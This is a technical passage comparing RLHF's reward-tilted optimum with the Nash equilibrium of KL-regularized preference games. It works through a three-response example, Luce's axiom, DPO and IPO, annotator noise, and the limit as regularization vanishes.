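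The second and third rows show where the axiom fails. If A is removed from the trained policy's options while the opponent is held fixed, the other responses keep their payoffs, so the odds between them don't change. The odds change only if the opponent loses A as well. In the game, both players choose from the same responses, so removing one always changes the opponent and therefore the payoffs of all the others. A quantal response player follows Luce's rule for given payoffs, but the payoffs depend on which responses are available.

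Removing a response changes the odds between the others more when the equilibrium policy gives that response often. Removing C changes the odds of A over B only from 8.55 to 9.61, because the opponent seldom gives C. Removing A changes the odds of B over C more than fivefold.

Whether this counts against the equilibrium depends on what the policy is for. If its responses will face strong competitors, the difference between B and C matters little, since both will lose. If a user will just read the response, the existence of A seems a poor reason to nearly ignore the difference between B and C. I expect most chatbot developers have the second case in mind, but maximizing win probability with a KL penalty optimizes for the first.

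Xu and colleagues argue that human preferences between texts don't satisfy Luce's axiom. Suppose people guess someone's favorite pet, and "dog" and "cat" are equally likely choices. Adding "feline" should split the choices for "cat" between the two words and leave "dog" at one half, but a model that obeys the axiom gives each of the three words a probability of one third.

The error matters in practice when annotators choose from longer lists. In one experiment, each query contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The learned reward ranked GPT-3.5's answers higher even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's. If 70% prefer GPT-4's style and divide their choices evenly among its three answers, each gets about 23%, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%.

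Xu and colleagues' criticism doesn't justify the equilibrium, because it concerns annotators who break the axiom and a reward model that assumes it. In the running example, the annotators satisfy the axiom and the trained policy breaks it. A compresses the odds between B and C because it beats both of them, regardless of whether its text resembles theirs.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a seemingly opposite result. In its simulations, RLHF violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, while maximal lotteries, which are equilibria of a preference game without the KL penalty, satisfy it. With two alternatives, RLHF gave nearly all its probability to the majority's choice. Adding a third alternative made RLHF switch to the other of the original two, while the maximal lottery did not change.

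The results are compatible because the reversal comes from fitting a reward to preferences that no Bradley–Terry reward represents exactly. A reward that fit them exactly would rank the two alternatives the same way with or without the third. The experiment also measures which alternative wins, whereas Luce's axiom concerns the exact ratio between two probabilities. In the running example, the unpenalized equilibrium always gives the best available response, so removing a worse one does not change it. The regularized equilibrium favors B over C in both cases, but the odds between them change.

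### Exact duplicates

A language model can word the same answer in many ways. Counting two wordings as separate responses doesn't change the answer's total probability under either the RLHF optimum or the Nash equilibrium, even though the equilibrium's odds between two responses depend on the whole set of responses.

Suppose we replace y with two exact copies, y₁ and y₂, which annotators treat identically, and split the reference probability μ(y) between them in any proportion. Under the Gibbs tilt, the copies' total probability equals y's old probability, because both have the same reward and so the same exponential multiplies both parts of μ(y). The total is also unchanged at the equilibrium. If we split π*(y) in the same proportion as μ(y), every response's win probability against the policy stays the same, because it depends only on the copies' total. Both copies therefore have y's old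 exponent, and the split policy satisfies the equilibrium condition. Since the equilibrium is unique, this policy is the new equilibrium. The fixed-opponent optimum also keeps its total if the opponent's total for the copies is unchanged.

Both methods handle the pet example correctly for the same reason. If the reference gives "dog" probability one half and "cat" and "feline" one quarter each, and all three have equal rewards, both solutions equal the reference. An annotator who obeys Luce's axiom counts each word on a list once, but a policy starts from reference probabilities that can already reflect the overlap between "cat" and "feline".

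*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) studies how duplicate responses affect reward learning, while the result above concerns the next step, from preferences to a policy. The paper requires that adding a clone of an existing response leave the learned reward function unchanged, given accurate win rates. This holds automatically under exact Bradley–Terry preferences, because the win rates determine every reward difference.

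Copies can also increase a response's total reference probability. Suppose the reference gives A, C and two copies of B one quarter each, so that B's total rises from one third to one half. Both methods then give B more often, as they should. Under the Gibbs tilt with β = 1.74, the odds of A over C stay at 31.4:1. At the equilibrium with τ = 0.2, they rise from 14.7:1 to 17.3:1. An opponent that gives B more often widens the gap between A's and C's win rates, because A beats B about 95% of the time and C beats B about 5% of the time.

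## Sensitivity to the regularization strength and to annotator noise

As the KL penalty weakens, both methods move from the reference policy toward always giving A. In the running example, the Gibbs tilt's log-odds of A over B and of B over C both equal 3/β, so halving β doubles them, but the equilibrium's log-odds don't follow such a simple rule.

### The equilibrium at different values of τ

| τ | A | B | C | Log-odds of A over B | Log-odds of B over C |
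|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.7% | 31.4% | 23.9% | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 26.3% | 16.9% | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 84.4% | 9.9% | 5.7% | 2.15 | 0.54 |
| 0.15 | 92.2% | 4.9% | 2.9% | 2.94 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 99.98% | 0.012% | 0.005% | 9.05 | 0.90 |

The log-odds of A over B rise steadily as τ falls. The log-odds of B over C rise to about 0.55 near τ = 0.25, fall to about 0.50 near τ = 0.125, and then rise again.

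The dip comes from the opponent. The log-odds of B over C equal B's lead over C in win probability, divided by τ. That lead is

P(B ≻ π*) − P(C ≻ π*) ≈ 0.453 − 0.408·π*(A),

so it shrinks as the equilibrium gives A more often. It is 27 percentage points at τ = 1, 10.9 points at τ = 0.2 and 5.2 points at τ = 0.1. Between the last two values, τ halves but the lead falls by slightly more than half, so the log-odds fall too. By τ = 0.1 the opponent gives A almost always and has little room left to change. The lead can't drop below 4.5 points, B's advantage over C against A itself, and from there the log-odds grow in proportion to 1/τ.

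Changing τ can therefore have a large effect on one pair of responses and almost none on another. As τ falls from 0.3 to 0.1, A's share rises from 71% to 98%, while the odds of B over C stay between 1.65 and 1.74 to 1.

### No single exchange rate between β and τ

For two responses with reward gap Δ, the matching coefficient is β = τΔ/(σ(Δ) − ½). It is about 4τ when Δ is small, 6.6τ at Δ = 3, and 12.1τ at Δ = 6, and it approaches 2τΔ for larger gaps.

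Training uses one coefficient for many prompts, so these differences matter even when every prompt has only two plausible responses. With τ = 0.2, the game multiplies the reference odds of the better response by 1.8 on a prompt with a reward gap of 0.5 and by 12 on a prompt with a gap of 6. RLHF with β = 4τ = 0.8 nearly matches the game on the first prompt, with a factor of 1.9, but multiplies the odds on the second by about 1,800. Raising β to 2.4 lowers the second factor to about 12, matching the game, but also lowers the first to 1.2.

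Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits a policy to comparisons without training a separate reward model, and under Bradley–Terry its optimum is the Gibbs tilt. Calandriello and colleagues study an online version, in which the policy being trained writes the responses that annotators compare. They prove that the Gibbs tilt remains a stationary point, meaning a policy at which the expected update is zero. They also prove that, with two responses, the regularized equilibrium is a stationary point only if annotators are evenly split. Their theorem uses the same coefficient for both methods, so it is consistent with the two-response case above, where the two solutions can be made to coincide for any Δ if β and τ can differ.

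With three responses, matching the Nash equilibrium on a single prompt can require two different values of β. At τ = 1, the RLHF optimum matches the equilibrium's odds of A over B when β = 8.4τ, and its odds of B over C when β = 11.1τ. Any single β fits worse as the penalty weakens, because the two values move apart, to 7.0τ and 27.6τ at τ = 0.2 and to 6.6τ and 66.6τ at τ = 0.05.

### Strong regularization

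When the penalty is very strong, both policies stay close to μ, and a first-order expansion gives the direction in which each one leaves it. For large τ the opponent π* is nearly μ, so the win probability in the equilibrium condition is nearly P(y ≻ μ). The exponential is nearly linear, and the average of P(y ≻ μ) over responses drawn from μ is ½, because μ wins half the time against itself. Therefore

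π*(y) ≈ μ(y)·[1 + (P(y ≻ μ) − ½)/τ],

with an error of order 1/τ². The same steps for the Gibbs tilt give

πᵦ(y) ≈ μ(y)·[1 + (r(y) − r̄)/β],

where r̄ is the average reward under μ. At τ = 1, the first formula gives 43.9%, 33.3% and 22.8% for A, B and C, within two percentage points of the exact equilibrium.

So the game's equilibrium initially moves along the win probability against the reference, and the RLHF optimum moves along the reward. These directions are the same in the running example, but not if B's reward is 5 instead of 3. RLHF then raises B's probability 57% as much as A's, while the game raises it only 36% as much. If all the rewards are close together, P(y ≻ μ) − ½ is about (r(y) − r̄)/4, so the directions are nearly the same, and setting β = 4τ again makes the two shifts about equal in size.

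When regularization is strong (large τ), the opponent's movement away from μ affects the policy only at order 1/τ², so the equilibrium and the optimum against a fixed opponent μ are the same to first order in 1/τ.

Strong regularization also makes the equilibrium easier to compute. Chen and colleagues prove that repeated best replies converge from any starting policy when τ is more than half the largest singular value of the matrix with entries P(y ≻ y') − ½. In the running example, this threshold is about 0.41, but best replies also converge at τ = 0.2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary because it also has to cover cyclic preferences. Munos and colleagues guarantee convergence at any regularization strength for their algorithm Nash-MD, which trains against a mixture of the current policy and μ. After T steps, the KL divergence of the equilibrium from the current policy is at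 most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound falls to 0.01 after about 20,000 steps at τ = 0.2 and 320,000 at τ = 0.05, although actual convergence may be much faster.

### The scale of the rewards

The Gibbs tilt depends only on r/β, so doubling both β and every reward leaves it unchanged. The equilibrium depends on r and τ separately, because the rewards pass through the logistic function before being divided by τ. For example, no value of τ makes rewards of 12, 6 and 0 give the same equilibrium as rewards of 6, 3 and 0 at τ = 0.2.

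The next table varies the reward scale and keeps both coefficients fixed, at τ = 0.2 and β ≈ 1.63. These values give A the same share under both methods in the original example. The second column shows how often annotators prefer A to B, or B to C.

| Rewards | Annotators follow the ranking | Gibbs tilt (A, B, C) | Equilibrium (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 73.1% | 54.5%, 29.5%, 16.0% | 68.3%, 22.4%, 9.3% |
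| 6, 3, 0 | 95.3% | 84.4%, 13.5%, 2.1% | 84.4%, 9.9%, 5.7% |
| 12, 6, 0 | 99.8% | 97.5%, 2.5%, 0.1% | 86.0%, 8.2%, 5.8% |
| gaps grow without limit | 100% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 86.1%, 8.2%, 5.8% |

As annotators approach perfect consistency, the reward gaps grow without bound, and the Gibbs tilt concentrates all its probability on A at any fixed β. The equilibrium barely changes, because A already wins 95% of its comparisons with B and can gain at most five percentage points.

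At equilibrium, the log-ratios of two responses differ by the difference in their win probabilities divided by τ. Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so this gap can't exceed 1/τ. At τ = 0.2, training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e⁵ ≈ 148, regardless of annotators' preferences. The same bound applies to the fixed-opponent optimum.

The equilibrium's total distance from the reference is also bounded. A player who switches from π* to μ avoids the whole penalty and at worst loses every comparison, so the switch gives a payoff of at least zero. At equilibrium, no switch can improve the player's payoff, so ½ − τ·KL(π*‖μ) must also be at least zero, which gives KL(π*‖μ) ≤ 1/(2τ). The Gibbs tilt has no such bound unless the rewards are bounded.

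The bound helps when a faulty reward model overrates a response, but it limits the policy just as much when the response really is that good. Suppose the reference policy produces some response one time in a million and the reward model scores it far above everything else. At τ = 0.2, the equilibrium produces it at most 0.015% of the time, whereas the Gibbs tilt produces it most of the time if the reward is high enough. For the response to make up even half of the equilibrium's output, τ would have to be about 0.07 or less.

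### Deterministic preferences and DPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use this contrast as their main argument for IPO, which targets the fixed-opponent optimum. Under the Gibbs tilt, the KL term has less effect as preferences become more deterministic.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* argues that inferred rewards are more likely to become infinite with real data. If 80% of annotators prefer y, three annotators chosen at random will all choose y about half the time, and most datasets contain only one comparison per pair. A method that fits the recorded choices exactly then infers an infinite reward from a moderate preference. DPO does this because it fits the policy directly to the comparisons. The paper argues that standard RLHF is less prone to this problem because developers regularize the reward model, which underfits and so keeps its rewards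 finite.

With two responses, deterministic preferences and a uniform reference, IPO gives the better response with probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 62% at τ = 1 and 92% at τ = 0.2. The regularized game gives the same answer because the opponent's policy makes no difference with two responses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on three responses, with one recorded comparison per pair and a consistent ranking, for 18,000 optimization steps with ten random seeds. DPO converged to always giving the top response at every τ they tried, while IPO's policy stayed closer to uniform when τ was larger. IPO's exact solution for that dataset at τ = 0.2 is 81.7%, 15.4% and 2.9%, from best to worst response. The equilibrium for the same ranking is in the last row of the table above.

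A response that has lost and never won has the opposite problem, since DPO pushes its probability toward zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect this to be much more common in practice, because many responses appear in only one or two comparisons when the response space is large and the dataset is small.

Later papers agree about DPO but disagree about the remedy. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, argue that IPO doesn't enforce the KL penalty either. The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the ratio between the winner's and the loser's probabilities, so multiplying both by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. The data then doesn't control how much probability goes to responses that annotators never saw. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had proved IPO's solution unique only when the comparisons cover the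 same responses as the reference policy, and their appendix gives an example with infinitely many solutions when the coverage is incomplete. The 1/τ bound therefore applies to the exact fixed-opponent optimum, but a policy that minimizes IPO's loss on a sparse dataset may violate it.

Bounding the payoff is one way to stop extreme rewards from overwhelming the penalty. Another is to keep the reward and change the penalty, as *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) does. It finds that DPO needs a large β to avoid overfitting, but that a large β biases the policy toward the reference even when the data would justify moving away. The paper's alternative, χPO, uses the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL when a policy concentrates on responses that the reference rarely gives. χPO avoids overfitting with a smaller β, and its bias is no worse than DPO's.

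Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues have a second objection to log-odds, which applies even with unlimited data. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds as much log-odds as raising it from 50% to 91%. They suggest this may be undesirable, and it's hard to see why the two improvements should count equally for a product that people use once per question. But log-odds may be closer to what a developer wants if the remaining 1% of cases are dangerous.

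### Sampling error and careless annotators

A policy that reacts more strongly to the reward scale also reacts more strongly to estimation error. Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses with a reward gap of 3. The standard error is about 2.1 percentage points for the observed win rate and about 0.47 for its log-odds. With τ = 0.2 and the matching β of 1.33, these errors shift the policy's log-odds by 0.11 in the game and by 0.35 in RLHF. At a gap of 6, there is a 78% chance that all 100 annotators choose the better response, which makes the fitted reward gap infinite. In that case, the game would shift the log-odds by 2.50 instead of the correct 2.49.

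Annotators can also be careless rather than uncertain. Suppose they pick at random in 10% of comparisons, so that every win probability P becomes 0.9P + 0.05. The added constant doesn't change the equilibrium, and multiplying payoffs by 0.9 is equivalent to dividing τ by 0.9. The equilibrium at τ = 0.2 with careless labels is therefore the same as the equilibrium at τ ≈ 0.222 with clean ones, which puts 81.1% on A, 12.0% on B and 6.9% on C. A developer who knows the rate of careless labels can undo this effect by lowering τ.

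Careless labels do more harm to RLHF. The observed log-odds become 2.28 for both A over B and B over C, and 2.90 for A over C. The first two don't add up to the third, so no Bradley–Terry reward fits exactly. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the maximum-likelihood reward gaps between A and B and between B and C are about 1.95 instead of 3, and with β ≈ 1.63 A's share drops from 84% to 72%. Lowering β would restore the original policy here, but only because the example's symmetry keeps the fitted rewards evenly spaced.

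If annotators are instead uniformly less decisive, so that every reward shrinks by the same factor, RLHF can compensate exactly by adjusting β, but the game can't do so by adjusting τ. Real annotators presumably combine both kinds of noise.

Munos and colleagues instead consider changes in the mix of annotators. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size produce a cycle among three responses, in which each response beats one of the others about two thirds of the time. RLHF without a penalty always gives the first response if one group is slightly smaller than the other two, and always gives the second if that group is slightly larger. The Nash equilibrium stays close to an equal mixture in both cases.

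The contrast depends on both the absence of the penalty and the presence of the cycle. At any fixed β, a small change in the groups only slightly changes the fitted rewards and the resulting Gibbs tilt. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, which cannot be cyclic, the equilibrium without a penalty jumps just as the RLHF optimum does when the top two responses swap ranks.

### A continuum of strictly ranked responses

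The equilibrium has a closed form when no two responses tie, annotators always prefer the better one, and no single response has appreciable probability under the reference policy μ. Let u be a response's reference quantile, the fraction of μ's output that ranks below it. A median response has u = ½, and u is uniformly distributed for responses drawn from μ.

Let f(u) be the ratio π*/μ at quantile u, and let F(u) be the equilibrium's total probability of responses ranked below u. Then F has derivative f. A response at quantile u beats exactly the responses below it, so its win probability against the equilibrium is F(u), and the equilibrium condition becomes

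F'(u) = exp(F(u)/τ)/Z.

Separating the variables and integrating from F(0) = 0 gives

τ·(1 − exp(−F(u)/τ)) = u/Z.

Setting F(1) = 1 fixes the constant: 1/Z = τk, where k = 1 − exp(−1/τ). Solving for F gives F(u) = −τ·log(1 − ku), and differentiating gives the equilibrium:

π*/μ = τk/(1 − ku).

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) solves a similar self-referential equation, but its objective is the best result among several samples from one policy. With a single sample, the solution reduces to an exponential in the quantile. According to the paper, the continuous formula is only approximate when many responses tie, as they do when the reward is the share of software tests a program passes.

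That exponential is also the fixed-opponent optimum against μ. A response at quantile u beats the reference with probability u, so the optimum is proportional to exp(u/τ). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) proves that no policy with the same KL divergence beats the reference more often. The paper's formula for the optimum's win rate, written in terms of τ, is 1/k − τ. The equilibrium has the same win rate against the reference, because its win rate is the average of u under π*, and integrating u·τk/(1 − ku) from 0 to 1 gives 1/k − τ.

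The two policies therefore beat the reference equally often at every τ, but the equilibrium is further from it. The equilibrium's divergence from the reference is 1/(2τ) + log(τk), and the fixed-opponent optimum's is 1/(τk) − 1/τ − 1 − log(τk).

| τ | Win rate against μ, both policies | KL, fixed-opponent optimum | KL, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2% | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 0.5 | 65.7% | 0.15 | 0.16 |
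| 0.2 | 80.7% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 1.30 | 2.70 |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 2.00 | 7.00 |

At τ = 1 the difference is negligible, as the first-order expansion predicts, but at τ = 0.05 the equilibrium's divergence is three and a half times as large. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference and keeps the best, comes within one percentage point of the highest possible win rate for its KL divergence. With n = 19, it beats the reference 95% of the time at a divergence of about 2.

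The extra divergence comes from the highest-ranked responses. At τ = 0.2, the equilibrium multiplies the density of the best responses by 29.5, while the fixed-opponent optimum multiplies it by only 5.0. The equilibrium also keeps more of the worst responses, multiplying their density by 0.20 instead of 0.03. For both policies, the multiplier for the best responses is e^(1/τ) times the multiplier for the worst. This is the largest ratio the bound allows, and both policies reach it because the best response wins every comparison and the worst loses every one.

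This extra concentration doesn't help against the reference, but it does help against a stronger opponent. The fixed-opponent optimum can't have a higher penalized payoff against the equilibrium than the equilibrium has against itself. Since the optimum's KL divergence is lower by 0.23 at τ = 0.2, its win rate against the equilibrium must be below 50% by at least 0.2 × 0.23, or about 4.7 percentage points. The equilibrium therefore wins at least 54.7% of comparisons between the two.

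## What happens as regularization vanishes

At τ = 0.05, the running example's equilibrium produces A 99.98% of the time, and the Gibbs tilt does the same at β ≈ 0.35. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, both policies approach the highest-reward response as their penalties go to zero, if there are finitely many responses and the reference policy gives each one positive probability.

Some researchers care more about this limit than about the penalized solutions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that a regularized equilibrium may not reflect people's actual preferences. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* similarly objects that the KL penalty in RLHF pulls the trained model toward a pretrained model that is not guaranteed to be aligned.

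### The common limit

Let y⁺ be the response with the highest reward, with no ties for now, and let y be a response whose reward is lower by Δ. For the Gibbs tilt,

πᵦ(y)/πᵦ(y⁺) = [μ(y)/μ(y⁺)]·exp(−Δ/β),

which goes to zero with β. Since there are finitely many such responses, their total probability goes to zero too, and y⁺ takes the rest.

For the equilibrium, the same ratio is

π*(y)/π*(y⁺) = [μ(y)/μ(y⁺)]·exp(−G/τ), where G = P(y⁺ ≻ π*) − P(y ≻ π*).

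The lead G depends on π*, which changes with τ, so the proof must show that G does not shrink to zero along with τ. Against any opponent response w, y⁺ wins with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(w)), which is strictly greater than y's probability of winning, σ(r(y) − r(w)). There are finitely many responses w, so the smallest of these advantages is positive. G is an average of the advantages, so it is at least as large as the smallest one for every τ. The exponential therefore goes to zero as τ does. In the running example, A's smallest advantage over B is 4.5 percentage points.

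The response y⁺ is also the Condorcet winner, because it beats each alternative with probability σ(Δ) > ½. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that when no two responses tie, the game without a penalty has a deterministic equilibrium if and only if a Condorcet winner exists, and that this equilibrium is then the only one. They conclude that the game and RLHF choose the same response under Bradley–Terry. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* derives the game's Condorcet consistency from known properties of maximal lotteries. It counts indifference as half a win, so annotators who choose at random when indifferent don't change the result.

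Shi and colleagues' condition for transformed payoffs covers both methods, since win probabilities and log-odds both satisfy it. They conclude that even if a learned preference model is badly wrong about margins, the unpenalized game will still select the Condorcet winner as long as the model puts every comparison on the correct side of 50%. RLHF without a penalty requires even less, because the fitted reward only has to rank the correct response first. Errors in the margins still affect how quickly the penalized policies approach the limit.

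Bradley–Terry rules out preference cycles. Liu and colleagues show that when a cycle leaves no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium without a KL penalty mixes several responses, while fully optimized RLHF tends to collapse to one.

### How quickly other responses disappear

As the equilibrium concentrates on y⁺, the lead G approaches the lead against y⁺ itself, which is ½ − σ(−Δ) = σ(Δ) − ½. For small τ,

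π*(y)/π*(y⁺) ≈ [μ(y)/μ(y⁺)]·exp(−(σ(Δ) − ½)/τ).

The relative error of this approximation goes to zero, because the total probability of the other responses vanishes much faster than τ.

The RLHF exponent, Δ/β, grows in proportion to the reward gap, but the game's exponent can't exceed 1/(2τ), however bad y is. This is half the 1/τ bound on log-ratios at any fixed τ, because near the limit y⁺ is compared mostly with itself and wins only half the time.

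Suppose the penalty in each method is weak enough that B is a million times less likely than A. Under RLHF, C is then a trillion times less likely than A, because the reward gap between A and C is twice the gap between A and B. In the game, C is only about four million times less likely than A, because B and C both lose to A nearly every time.

Liu and colleagues concentrate on the limit because KL coefficients are typically small in practice. How small a coefficient must be to approximate the limit depends on the reference policy. A language model may give any particular long answer a probability of e^(−100) or less. Even if annotators always prefer that answer to any other, 1/(2τ) has to exceed 100 for the equilibrium to give it almost always, so τ has to be below about 0.005. If the answer's reward is 3 above all the others, RLHF needs β below about 0.03 to do the same. The limit describes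 what the objectives favor in principle, but a policy trained with an ordinary coefficient may be far from it.

### Ties for the highest reward

Suppose several responses share the highest reward, and let T be the set of those responses. Both methods give equal log-ratios to responses with equal rewards, so the odds between responses in T are the same as under the reference policy for every β and τ. The probability of responses outside T goes to zero as before, so both limits are the reference policy restricted to T.

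For example, suppose we add a response A′ with reward 6 to the running example, and the reference gives A 30%, A′ 10%, and B and C 30% each. As the penalties vanish, both methods approach 75% A and 25% A′.

When the penalty is exactly zero, every mixture of A and A′ maximizes expected reward and is an equilibrium of the game. A vanishing penalty selects one of these mixtures. The theorem of Liu and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes that no two responses tie.

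When two responses have nearly equal rewards, the equilibrium barely favors the higher-reward one until the penalty is very weak. If their rewards are 6 and 5.9 and their reference probabilities are equal, the equilibrium's odds between them are about 1.3 to 1 at τ = 0.1 and about 12 to 1 at τ = 0.01.

### The equilibrium closest to the reference

For the game, a more general argument shows which equilibrium the vanishing penalty selects. It doesn't use Bradley–Terry.

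Let ν be any equilibrium of the game without a penalty. In the regularized game, π* scores at least ½ against every policy, including ν:

P(π* ≻ ν) − τ·KL(π*‖μ) + τ·KL(ν‖μ) ≥ ½.

Munos and colleagues use the same property of π* in their convergence proof for Nash-MD. No policy beats ν when there is no penalty, so P(π* ≻ ν) ≤ ½. Combining the two inequalities gives

KL(π*‖μ) ≤ KL(ν‖μ).

At every τ, then, the regularized equilibrium is at least as close to the reference as any unregularized equilibrium is.

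As τ goes to zero, π* converges to the unregularized equilibrium closest to μ in KL divergence. The policies over finitely many responses form a compact set, so every sequence of regularized equilibria has a convergent subsequence. The penalties vanish along it because the KL divergence can't exceed log(1/μ_min), where μ_min is the smallest reference probability. The limiting policy therefore wins at least half the time against every opponent, so it is an unregularized equilibrium. By the inequality above, no other unregularized equilibrium is closer to μ. There is exactly one closest equilibrium because the unregularized equilibria form a convex set and the KL divergence is strictly convex. Every convergent subsequence therefore has this same limit, so the full sequence converges to it.

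With ties under Bradley–Terry, the unregularized equilibria are the mixtures of responses in T. For such a mixture,

KL(ν‖μ) = log(1/μ(T)) + KL(ν‖μ_T),

where μ_T is the reference restricted to T. The first term is fixed and the second is smallest at ν = μ_T, which agrees with the direct argument. RLHF has an analogous property. The Gibbs tilt can't have a higher expected reward than a reward-maximizing policy, so it must have at most the same KL divergence, or the reward-maximizing policy would score better on the penalized objective.

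Wang and colleagues reach an unregularized equilibrium while keeping the penalty coefficient fixed. They solve the regularized game, make its equilibrium the new reference, and repeat. They prove that each new equilibrium is closer to the set of unregularized equilibria than the last, and that the sequence converges to one of them. In the running example at τ = 0.2, A's share is 84.4% after one round, 98.2% after two and 99.8% after three. Applying the same procedure to RLHF for n rounds gives exactly the Gibbs tilt with coefficient β/n.

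Under Bradley–Terry, this method also preserves the odds between tied top responses, so it reaches the same limit as a vanishing penalty. Like a vanishing penalty, it does not keep later policies near the original reference.

### When annotators are perfectly consistent

The argument for the common limit relies on y⁺ having a strict advantage against every opponent response. The advantage is not always strict when annotators always choose the better response, because A and B then both beat C every time. The limit is still A, since always giving A is the only unregularized equilibrium, but the odds between the losing responses behave differently.

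With perfectly consistent annotators, B and C both lose every comparison with A. B's lead over C comes only from comparisons with B and C themselves, and equals

P(B ≻ π*) − P(C ≻ π*) = ½·(1 − π*(A)).

As τ falls, 1 − π*(A) shrinks roughly like exp(−1/(2τ)), much faster than τ. The lead divided by τ therefore goes to zero, and the odds of B over C return to the reference's odds.

With any noise, B sometimes beats A, and does so more often than C does. Once A dominates the equilibrium, B's lead over C settles at a positive number. Dividing this lead by an ever smaller τ makes the odds of B over C grow without bound. The table shows these odds for three levels of annotator consistency, assuming a uniform reference. Each percentage is the probability that annotators prefer A to B, or B to C.

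| τ | 95.3% (rewards 6, 3, 0) | 99.8% (rewards 12, 6, 0) | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.72 | 1.43 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | 1.68 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| 0.05 | 2.46 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 9.47 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 11.8 | 1.00 |

The limiting odds of B over C depend on which limit is taken first. If annotators become perfectly consistent and τ then goes to zero, the odds approach 1. If τ goes to zero first, the odds are infinite at every finite reward gap, and they stay infinite as annotators become more consistent.

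The middle column looks perfectly consistent until τ is close to 0.0025, which is B's lead over C when the opponent responds with A. This lead shrinks roughly as e^(−Δ), where Δ is B's reward gap to A. At a gap of 20, τ would have to fall to about two billionths before B's lead over C noticeably affected the equilibrium.

The relative odds of B and C hardly matter while the model can give A, because both have almost no probability. They would matter if a filter blocked A after training and the system drew another response. If β were small, the Gibbs tilt would then give B nearly every time, whereas the equilibrium might give B and C in almost the same proportions as the untrained model.

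### When the common limit fails

If the reference policy gives the best response zero probability, both methods approach the best of the responses with positive probability. In the running example, if μ(A) = 0, both approach B, even though A is the Condorcet winner. Removing the penalty would make A available again, so the result at zero penalty differs from the limit. If μ(A) is tiny but positive, both methods still approach A, but the penalty must be weaker before they get close.

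The limit can also fail to exist if there are infinitely many responses and no highest reward. Suppose response n has reward n and reference probability 2^(−n), for n = 1, 2, 3, …. The Gibbs tilt is then defined only if the sum of 2^(−n)·e^(n/β) is finite, which requires β > 1/log 2 ≈ 1.44. At smaller β the RLHF objective has no upper bound, so it has no optimum. The game has an equilibrium at every τ > 0, because win probabilities never exceed one. But as τ falls to zero, that equilibrium shifts to responses with ever higher rewards, and the probability of each response goes to zero. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* assumes a maximum response length, which makes the set of responses finite and removes the problem.

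The two solutions disagree more seriously when policies are restricted, as in the example from Munos and colleagues with rewards 0, log 9 and log 2. The table gives the example's win probabilities.

| | against y₁ | against y₂ | against y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ (reward 0) | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/3 |
| y₂ (reward log 9 ≈ 2.20) | 9/10 | 1/2 | 9/11 |
| y₃ (reward log 2 ≈ 0.69) | 2/3 | 2/11 | 1/2 |

Without restrictions, both methods approach y₂. Now allow only policies with π(y₁) = 2π(y₂). Each of these policies gives y₃ with some probability and otherwise draws from the mixture (2/3, 1/3, 0), so only the weight t on that mixture can vary. The expected reward is

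t·(log 9)/3 + (1 − t)·log 2 ≈ 0.732t + 0.693(1 − t),

which is highest at t = 1. The reward-optimal policy is therefore (2/3, 1/3, 0). But (0, 0, 1), which always gives y₃, beats it with probability

(2/3)·(2/3) + (1/3)·(2/11) = 50/99.

More generally, a policy with weight t beats one with weight t′ with probability ½ + (t′ − t)/198. Lowering t raises the probability of winning against every opponent, so the equilibrium policy always outputs y₃.

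The disagreement comes from the curvature of the logistic function. Compared with y₃, the mixture gives a response whose reward is 0.69 lower two thirds of the time and 1.50 higher one third of the time, so its average reward is slightly higher. In win probability against y₃, the worse response is 16.7 points below 50% and the better one is 31.8 points above it. The worse response is twice as likely, and 31.8 is less than twice 16.7, so the mixture beats y₃ less than half the time.

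If the restriction stays in place, the two methods still disagree under an ordinary KL penalty. For example, the reference policy (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) satisfies the restriction with t = ½. Among the allowed policies, the RLHF optimum has odds of exp(0.039/β) for the mixture over y₃, while the equilibrium has odds of exp(−1/(198τ)). As β and τ go to zero, the RLHF optimum approaches the mixture and the equilibrium approaches y₃, which are opposite ends of the allowed range, and neither approaches the Condorcet winner, y₂.

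Restricting the allowed policies can create cycles between them even when the responses have a consistent ranking. Another example from Munos and colleagues has nine responses, numbered 1 to 9, in which the higher number always wins. One policy chooses evenly among 2, 4 and 9, a second among 1, 6 and 8, and a third among 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. Bradley–Terry rewards with large, equal gaps between consecutive responses give nearly the same win rates, and all three policies have the same expected reward. A small increase in the reward of response 9 would make the first policy the unique RLHF choice among the three, although the third would still beat it more often than not.

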